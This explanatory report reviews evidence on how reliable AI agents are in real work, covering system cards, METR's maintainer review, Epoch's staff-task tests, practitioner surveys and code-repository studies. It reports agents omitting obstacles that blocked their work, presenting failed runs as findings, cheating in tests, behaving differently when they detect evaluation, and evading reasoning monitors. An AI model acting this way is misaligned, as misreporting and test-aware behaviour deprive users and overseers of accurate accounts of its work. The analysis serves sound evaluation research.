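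A model with a low cheating rate may still be dishonest in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol lead Gray Swan's table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so a company that uses the models in a different harness may see more of them.

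For the refund shop, an omission like this could be worse than an obvious failure. An employee can look into a missing delivery record if the agent reports it, but if the agent only tells the customer that it can't give a refund, nobody knows that anything went wrong.

### When the agent can tell it is a test

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). This makes it harder to apply test results to real use, because the agent might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

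Let r be the share of test runs that the agent recognises as tests, a its rate of cheating in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The test then measures

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test runs as tests and cheats in 0.5% of those, but cheats in 5% of the rest. The measured cheating rate is 0.95%. If the agent never mistakes customers' requests for tests, it would cheat on 5% of them, over five times the measured rate.

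The measured rate of cheating could also be too high. An agent that treats a test as a hacking exercise where cheating is allowed may behave better when handling a real customer's money. A developer who doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low can't correct it by adding a safety margin.

Researchers can compare runs in which an agent mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison isn't conclusive, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it recognises are probably less realistic. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the absence of a remark about being tested is weaker evidence than it used to be that an agent hasn't recognised the test. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from old customer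 requests, but they still have to check what the agent does in use.

### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Even when an agent passes a test without cheating, its work may not be good enough. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether the people who run the software projects would accept code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark counts a change as a success if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others.

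METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, which are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The automated tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests rejected good work, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 tasks.

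The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. They accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their reasons. They also recorded how close it was to being acceptable.

METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, an agent whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

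After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. The calculation goes like this:

- The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%.
- The unadjusted merge rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21% of attempts.
- The maintainers therefore accepted about 37% of the changes that had passed.
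- Dividing by 0.68 gives 55%, so about 45% would not be merged.

METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in that last figure because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The share of passing changes that would not be merged could therefore be between about 31% and 53%.

The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers were as arbitrary in judging the agents' changes as in judging the human ones. If they recognised some of the human changes as already merged, they may have judged those more generously, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR also asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

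Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults, such as breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem despite passing the tests. Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reviewers accepted few additional changes because many of those that newly passed had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

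Maintainers can reject changes over small details, so METR also counted every change that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this more lenient standard. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

The study provides only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

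METR cautions that its results do not show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the human versions of these changes were short, averaging about 17 lines. Merge rates for agents' changes in live projects are not directly comparable, because developers can choose what to submit and revise it first. Still, the study shows that a company using these agents should have expected to reject or repair a large share of the code that passed the tests.

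### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

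Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

Some errors were basic. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

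In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Graders scored the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use models for this grading.

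Two results met the standard Epoch would expect from a contractor, though not the higher one it expects from its staff. Both came from Claude models analysing a data centre. A company that already pays contractors for such analysis might therefore be able to use those models.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar index scores and did equally well at Epoch's work, so models with similar scores do sometimes perform similarly at it.

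The index still separates models that differ widely in ability. In October, models with downloadable weights, which generally trail the leaders on such tests, struggled even with clearly defined tasks. An index built from many tests seems useful for making a shortlist, but a company would need to try the top two models on its own work to choose between them.

Even the 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The models might also have scored differently on a second attempt at each task.

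No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, only tasks they can't do will remain. The result shows that models can't yet do these particular jobs unaided, but it doesn't measure what share of Epoch's work they can do.

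### Other professional work

GDPx, a test with a different selection of work, puts the same two models in the opposite order. The research company SemiAnalysis built it from 206 tasks, which came from 14 specialist suppliers and cover 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although Astra did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. The fields average fewer than 19 tasks each, so the overall ranking is more reliable than the ranking in any one field.

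The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and people judge whether the results are acceptable. A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues quotes its figures for models from 2025. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects (six) to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7% (four). Of the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Current models would probably do better, since scores on other tests have risen so much.

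Much of the gap between the freelance test's 2.5% and Epoch's 65% comes from how the two tests score work. Epoch gives credit for each requirement met, while the freelance test counts only whole projects. Under that stricter scoring, every model in Epoch's November round would get 0%.

The p^n formula shows how much the share of requirements an agent meets can differ from the share of jobs it completes in full. If a job has 20 requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Requirements in real jobs aren't independent or equally hard, so this is only an illustration. Still, an agent can get much better at meeting individual requirements before it completes many more jobs in full.

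### What a reviewer's verdict leaves open

A buyer also needs to know how much time the agent saves, which an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show. Suppose a report takes an employee eight hours to write. If checking the agent's draft takes one hour and repairing it takes three, the agent saves four hours even though a reviewer would reject the draft. If the draft contains a hidden error like GPT-6 Astra's text limit, checking it properly might take most of the eight hours. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves.

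These studies are small because experts' time is expensive. METR's maintainers reviewed 343 changes, including those written by humans. At half an hour each, that would take about 170 hours from people who know the projects well. Newer models are usually available by the time a team has paid for such a study and written it up.

Reviewers also disagree with each other, and more reviews by the same people don't fix that. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. METR randomly assigned each scikit-learn change to one of two maintainers, so the study can't show how often the two would disagree about the same change. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task, which accounts for disagreement better but costs five times as much as a single review.

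The reviewer's standard may also differ from the buyer's. Epoch publishes its charts, so a crowded one is a failure, but the same chart might be fine in an email to a colleague. For refunds, the buyer's standard may be stricter. An expert reading a polite, accurate reply would probably approve it, but the shop also needs to know that the agent hasn't paid the customer twice.

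## Surveys and interviews with teams that run agents

Companies rarely publish how they test their agents or what they let them do, so researchers have to ask them. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Melissa Pan, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues at Berkeley, IBM and several other institutions, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about deployed agents (those in production or in a pilot with real users).

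Only 111 of the 306 people said what stage their system had reached, so it would be wrong to conclude that 28% of agents reach users.

### How many people answered

Almost all of the survey's 47 questions were optional, and the questions about testing were in a second part that respondents had to opt into, so the testing figures come from about 30 people. The table gives the counts behind the main figures, some calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for a random sample of that size.

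| Finding | Answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before the agent needs a person | 41 of 60 survey answers | 68% | 56–79% |
| At most 4 steps | 28 of 60 survey answers | 47% | 35–59% |
| Uses human review | 23 of 31 survey answers | 74% | 57–86% |
| Uses model graders | 16 of 31 survey answers | 52% | 35–68% |
| Compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 12 of 31 survey answers | 39% | 24–56% |
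| Uses a structured workflow | 16 of 20 teams | 80% | 58–92% |
| Uses models without further training | 14 of 20 teams | 70% | 48–85% |
| Has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 teams | 75% | 53–89% |

Neither group was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than this.

### Few steps between people

Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" an agent can carry out before it needs input from its user. That user may be a customer, although they describe the answers as steps before "human intervention", which suggests supervision. About 40% of the deployed agents mainly serve people outside the company. The refund agent would fall into the lowest group, because it makes three lookups and then asks the customer for consent. Some of the low counts may therefore reflect the need for a customer's reply and have little to do with developers' caution.

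The figures also don't measure the length of the whole task. An agent that stops for approval every ten steps can still do a 100-step task if it gets nine approvals.

Where the person does check the work, short stretches help a lot, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. The interviewed teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs made users wait. Agents in research or prototype stages tended to have looser limits. This is consistent with teams tightening the limits before launch, but the survey didn't follow any single agent from prototype to production.

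Most of the interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance, and some of these workflows had more than 20 stages. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves programs to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in an isolated environment, where automated tests check the result before anything goes live.

The teams chose their models by trying the most capable ones they could get, and 17 of the 20 used closed commercial models. They considered the fees negligible next to the pay of the nurses and engineers whose time the agents saved. Few trained the models further, partly because that work may be wasted when the provider releases a new version. An upgrade can also break an agent whose prompts and tests suit the old model, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones.

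### Testing without a test suite

The survey asked people to tick every method that gave them confidence in their agent, and human review was ticked for 74% of deployed agents. According to the paper's abstract, these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers don't show which method people rely on most. About 12 of the 16 agents evaluated with model graders also had human review.

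Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in production. Of the five teams that had built a set, one wrote it from scratch with experts and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. A company that supplies communication agents couldn't use one set for all its clients, because each client had its own tools and local dialect. Another team did no automated testing and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

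Most of the surveyed teams couldn't show that their agent was better than what it replaced. About 12 of 31 had compared it with an alternative, such as ordinary software or people doing the job. Eight said no alternative existed, and the other 11 hadn't made a comparison. Of those who had made one, 83% preferred the agent, but that is probably only 10 people out of 12. Teams that preferred the alternative would mostly have switched their agents off, so they would be missing from the sample.

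### How unreliable agents reach production

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in developing agents. The survey supports this only loosely. Eleven of 29 people ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes speed, computing limits and the ability to serve more users. They were also ranking the categories by importance, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. The interviews are better evidence, because many of the teams' design decisions make sense only as protection against an unreliable agent.

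The paper calls it a paradox that so many agents reach production when reliability is the main obstacle. Teams manage this by limiting the damage an unreliable agent can do. Some agents can only read data, and others work on an isolated copy until their changes pass a set of checks. Some have the same access rights as the employee using them. Agents that deal with outside customers often follow a fixed sequence of actions and need a person's approval at critical points. Many teams also start with their own employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

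One of the interviewed teams runs an agent that helps engineers find out why an online service has failed. The agent can read information about the live system but can't change it, and its tools hide the details of that system behind a simpler interface. The agent writes a report, and an engineer decides what to do.

A moderately reliable agent can be useful in this role because it can't change the live system. Suppose it gives the right answer for 80 of 100 incidents, each right answer saves an engineer 30 minutes, and each wrong one wastes 10. The agent then saves 40 hours and wastes a little over three. If an agent with the same accuracy could change the live system, one of its 20 wrong answers might cause an outage that did more harm than the saved time was worth.

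Another team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent works on its own within each stage but can't change the order. A model grader rates its confidence in each answer, and answers with low ratings go to experts.

This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower ratings, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this wasn't always true when agents rated their own work. The insurance team also has experts check a random sample of the highly rated answers. Without such checks, the team might learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval was delayed or someone lost money.

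Other evidence suggests that restrictions like these are common but often incomplete. In the open-source projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed, quality controls mostly checked basic functions and limited high-risk actions. These controls gave partial protection, because many projects restricted only some of the ways a model could act. Companies may be stricter with agents that handle their customers' data.

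*Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) describes a survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Among the engineers and architects who said their company had deployed agents too fast, 63% had discovered an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about, and 36% couldn't switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes. A team can't rely on a restriction if it doesn't know what its agent can reach. The percentages exclude respondents who didn't say their company had moved too fast, and the survey comes from Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring agents.

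### What a sample of survivors can't show

*Measuring Agents in Production* claims in its plain-language summary that "the best agents are deliberately simple". The study can't establish this, because it didn't measure how well the agents worked and its main results exclude agents that never reached users. If 80% of abandoned agents also used structured workflows, the workflows wouldn't explain why the others reached users. To find out whether simplicity helps, researchers would have to interview teams whose agents failed, and those teams probably have less reason to talk.

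The sample also leans towards the researchers' own contacts. Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew at large technology companies, and circulated the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams came from established companies. The researchers acknowledge this and present their results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

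People in different roles may also describe the same systems differently. In Monte Carlo's survey, 58% of leaders said their organisation had agreed on written criteria for when an agent is ready to deploy, but only 46% of engineers and architects did. Most of Pan and colleagues' respondents were engineers, who may be better informed than leaders, but nobody inspected their systems. The researchers are now working on direct audits.

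The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is about six times as long as o3's. A team that set a limit of ten steps for o3 might reasonably allow more steps today.

### More permission to write

A 2026 survey suggests that companies have loosened their limits. Notion, which makes workplace software, ran the survey with the hosting company Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners, and collected 1,053 responses between May 16 and June 15 from people building with AI. Among those using agents, the share whose agents could write data, rather than only read it, had risen from 52% to 90% in a year.

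Sixty-five per cent of agent users let agents make changes with a human in the loop, and 25% allowed full autonomy. The most common controls were human approvals (73%) and limits on access (60%). Companies seem to have moved from forbidding changes by agents to allowing them with human approval.

However, the survey measured permissions, not the number of steps between approvals. An agent that asks for approval before every database change might take 200 steps between changes, so the results can't show whether the limit of ten steps is still typical.

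The rise in write access may also partly reflect who answered. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk about the survey, Yaron (2026) points out that each year's sample is separate and doesn't represent the whole industry. Reported agent use roughly doubled to 95%, which Yaron thought seemed high. The sponsors' published figures also differ. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) puts write access at 89%, a trivial difference, but puts the use of models with downloadable weights at 45%, compared with Notion's 54%. Neither discrepancy could explain a 38-point rise in write access, but small changes in these surveys don't mean much. The sponsors also sell or invest in AI products, so they benefit if agents appear to be widely used.

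The figure for full autonomy is especially uncertain. PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production* describes another survey in which 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval, compared with Notion's 25%. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. A developer whose coding agent edits files freely but can't release the program might say both that the agent has full autonomy over its tools and that a person has to approve the result.

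### Where "only 5%" comes from

A widely repeated claim is that only 5% of companies have agents in production. One source is *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a report by Cleanlab, which sells tools for making AI more reliable. In August 2025 Cleanlab set out to survey engineering leaders with agents in production, and 95 of the 1,837 people who responded (5.2%) qualified.

Cleanlab introduces this result by saying that most AI projects never reach production, but it counted people, not projects. The other 1,742 people may have been running pilots, still building their first agent, or not interested in having one. Only those who had tried and given up would count as failures, and Cleanlab doesn't report how many did.

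Other surveys produced very different figures. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reported 57% three months later, and Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) reported 49%. Both companies sell software for building or running agents.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Agents in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | August 2025 | 1,837 engineering and AI leaders | 5% |
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 professionals, 63% of them in technology | 57% |
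| Sekuj | Published April 2026 | 260 people at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Nearly half of engineers and architects, and another 39% in limited production |
| Temporal | Published August 2026 | More than 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK | 49% |

Cleanlab's 5% excludes pilots and requires live interactions with users, while LangChain's 57% comes from people who are probably much more likely than most to be building agents. Adoption can't have risen from 5% to 57% in the three months between the surveys, and none of these samples supports an estimate for companies in general.

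Cleanlab links its 5% figure to the better-known claim that 95% of organisations get no meaningful value from AI. That claim comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT. The two percentages measure different things, and it is a coincidence that they add up to 100%. A company can have a live agent that isn't worth its cost, or get plenty of value from AI without running an agent.

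Another popular figure comes from the consultancy Gartner, which forecast in June 2025 that companies would scrap over 40% of agent projects by 2027. Pan and colleagues cite a Reuters story about this forecast as one of three sources for their statement that agent deployments often fail or underdeliver. The other two are a test of web agents and a comparison of companies' marketing with users' experience. None of the three measures what share of deployments failed.

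### Results that suit the seller

LangChain's survey also covers testing, and its sample is much larger than Pan and colleagues'. Among organisations that evaluate their agents, 60% used human review and 53% used model graders. Pan and colleagues found 74% and 52%, which is roughly similar given how few people answered their questions.

The two studies differ more on test suites. LangChain found that 52% of organisations tested agents on prepared sets before release, whereas only five of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had a benchmark set. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, because a developer could call 15 saved prompts a test set even without written expected outputs. LangChain also found that 23% of organisations with agents in production didn't evaluate them at all. LangChain sells evaluation tools, so it benefits from a high figure, but the figure could also be too low because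 respondents may be embarrassed to admit that they don't evaluate their agents.

Anthropic sells models, so its interest differs from that of companies that sell monitoring. *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), based on Anthropic's survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, found that eight in ten organisations believed their agents had already delivered a measurable return. People who approved the spending may not be the best judges of whether it paid off. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring, found that 64% of respondents had deployed agents faster than their teams were ready for. Both results could be true, since a company can profit from an agent it struggles to maintain.

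*The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* (Wells, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 practitioners by Galileo, an evaluation company. Its findings favour the sponsor's product more clearly than those of the other surveys do. Of teams that tested 90–100% of their system's behaviour, 70% reported excellent reliability, compared with 32% of those that tested less than half. Teams that spent at least 40% of their development time on evaluation also scored 26.7 points higher on reliability.

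Evaluation may well improve reliability, but the survey can't show how much. The teams judged their own reliability, and teams with simple agents can test nearly everything and would have few failures anyway. Wells doesn't give the share of teams that spend 40% of their time on evaluation, so it is unclear whether that is typical.

Wells also interprets incident counts in whichever way favours more testing. Teams that skipped tests for "low-risk" behaviour reportedly had 2.3 times as many incidents as those that tested comprehensively, and Wells treats the extra incidents as a result of not testing. But when an imaginary telecommunications company in the article starts testing thoroughly and its reported incidents triple, Wells presents this as a success because the company can now see its failures. Wells adds that many of the 8.4% of teams that reported no incidents had no means of detecting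 them. If so, a low count can mean either that an agent is reliable or that its team can't detect failures, and the survey provides no way to distinguish the two.

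## Field data on agents in use

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas usage logs and public code repositories record what people and agents did. These records contain much less information about the quality of the work.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents built on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a run can contain many turns.

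The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only reason. Users may also have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

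Turn length doesn't measure the quality of the work, because the logs record when Claude stopped but not whether its work was right. An agent that is waiting for a slow test or building the wrong feature can also run for 45 minutes. In Anthropic's logs, 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A faster model would also finish the same job in a shorter turn, so turn length could fall as models improve.

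By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

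Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) seemed irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and some of the actions were probably simulated.

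A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91–92% of sessions ended in at least partial success, but only 28–33% ended in "verified" success. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%. Verified success requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or a user's confirmation, and a session can succeed without leaving any.

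Claude rated both the session's success and the user's expertise from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterwards.

### Merges and who approves them

Public repositories give some evidence of how often agents' code changes are accepted. On GitHub, a developer or agent proposes a change as a pull request, and someone with the right permissions can merge it into the project. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents. In popular projects, 76.8% of people's pull requests were accepted, compared with 65.3% from OpenAI's Codex, 48.9% from Devin and 38.2% from GitHub Copilot.

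A year later, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reported rates of 87.1% for Codex, 61.3% for Devin and 80.5% for Copilot. The agents had probably improved, but the two counts cover different sets of projects, and projects vary a lot in what they accept.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people for code that configures servers and networks. Pull requests that agents wrote without disclosure had a merge rate of 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for people's. But agents had done more of their work in projects that merge almost everything. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for size and other differences, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's.

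Projects with more experience of an agent also tend to accept more of its fixes. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, projects that had never seen the agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. Some of the experienced projects may have learned to use the agent well, and others may be less strict.

A merge is good evidence of quality only if someone independent reviewed the change first. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found that 95% of 2,019 pull requests from Claude Code users were merged by the person who opened them. The typical pull request took less than half an hour to merge. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found much more review in their sample of projects. The share of agents' merged pull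 requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for human-written ones by early 2026.

| Study | Pull requests | What counts as unreviewed | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Agents' pull requests in popular projects, 2025 | No recorded review by a person or a bot | 58% (75% for people's) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged pull requests, early 2026 | No human review | Approaching 14% |
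| Amplifying | 230 merged pull requests by agents, May–June 2026 | No human reviewer other than the author | 44% |
| Hua | 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users, May–July 2026 | No approval from another account | 90% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how to treat the developer who started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Hua's sample also includes many people working in their own repositories, where there may be nobody else to review the code.

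A merge by the developer who ran the agent shows only that the developer was satisfied with the work. The maintainers in METR's blind review had much stricter standards.

### Reverts and later fixes

What happens to code after it is merged might indicate its quality better than the merge itself. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for signs that developers had reverted (undone) a change within 90 days. These signs appeared for 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

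The Codex result is less impressive than it looks. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects where agents had also worked. All the agents together had only 9,750 pull requests in those projects, but the comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone. Many of the Codex pull requests must therefore come from other projects, which may revert changes less often.

Kraishan's method may also count too many reverts. It flags a change if a later commit to the same file has a message that looks like a revert, but that commit might undo somebody else's work. Hua used a 30-day window and counted only later pull requests that named the one they were undoing. That study found 18 around its model upgrades, among roughly 15,000 pull requests. Its rate is about 0.1% and Kraishan's is about 10%, so they can't both be measuring how often developers regret a merge.

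Counting reverts also misses the more common case, in which someone repairs the code instead. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Developers changed or deleted agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agents' lines (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

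Agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points. Review may have caught problems early, but projects that review more probably differ in other ways too. The six project characteristics in the analysis explained only 6% of the variation.

The extra bug fixes may partly result from how Xia and Miller sorted the changes. They used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94 with one author's labels on 100 commits (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found agreement of only 0.38 for keyword rules on their own data, and about 0.7 for language models. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis, the result on corrective changes depended on which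 method they used.

Rahman and colleagues tried 88 versions of the survival analysis. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than people's. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than people's code in more versions than chance would explain.

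### Taking away a stronger model

Developers choose their own models and may give the hardest work to the best one, so it's hard to tell how much a better model helps. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive made it unavailable to all its users for 19 days. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

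Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades changed it by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%.

The merge rate had little room to improve, because the Fable 5 users were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before the model's release. Hua therefore looked at outcomes with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour and failing automated checks, and found no clear change in those either.

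Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a better model would help only once people gave it harder jobs, and the pull requests showed no sign of harder jobs in the first week after an upgrade. Counting merges also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a month's work. The study is good evidence that an 11-point lead on a test needn't produce a visible change in everyday merges, but its title overstates this finding, because a developer could finish the same number of changes in less time.

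### How much work a merged change contains

Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work in merged changes instead of counting them. Its analysis covers 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each day's work by 41 core contributors.

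| Quarter | Days of work | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The estimates that put 24 hours' work in a single day are rough, which weakens them as evidence that AI helps. If they were accurate, the evidence would be strong, because no engineer could do that much by hand in a normal day. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were 2.5 times too high, a day estimated at 24 hours' work would contain less than ten. Epoch also assigned work to days by commit date, so several days of uncommitted work could appear as one very productive day.

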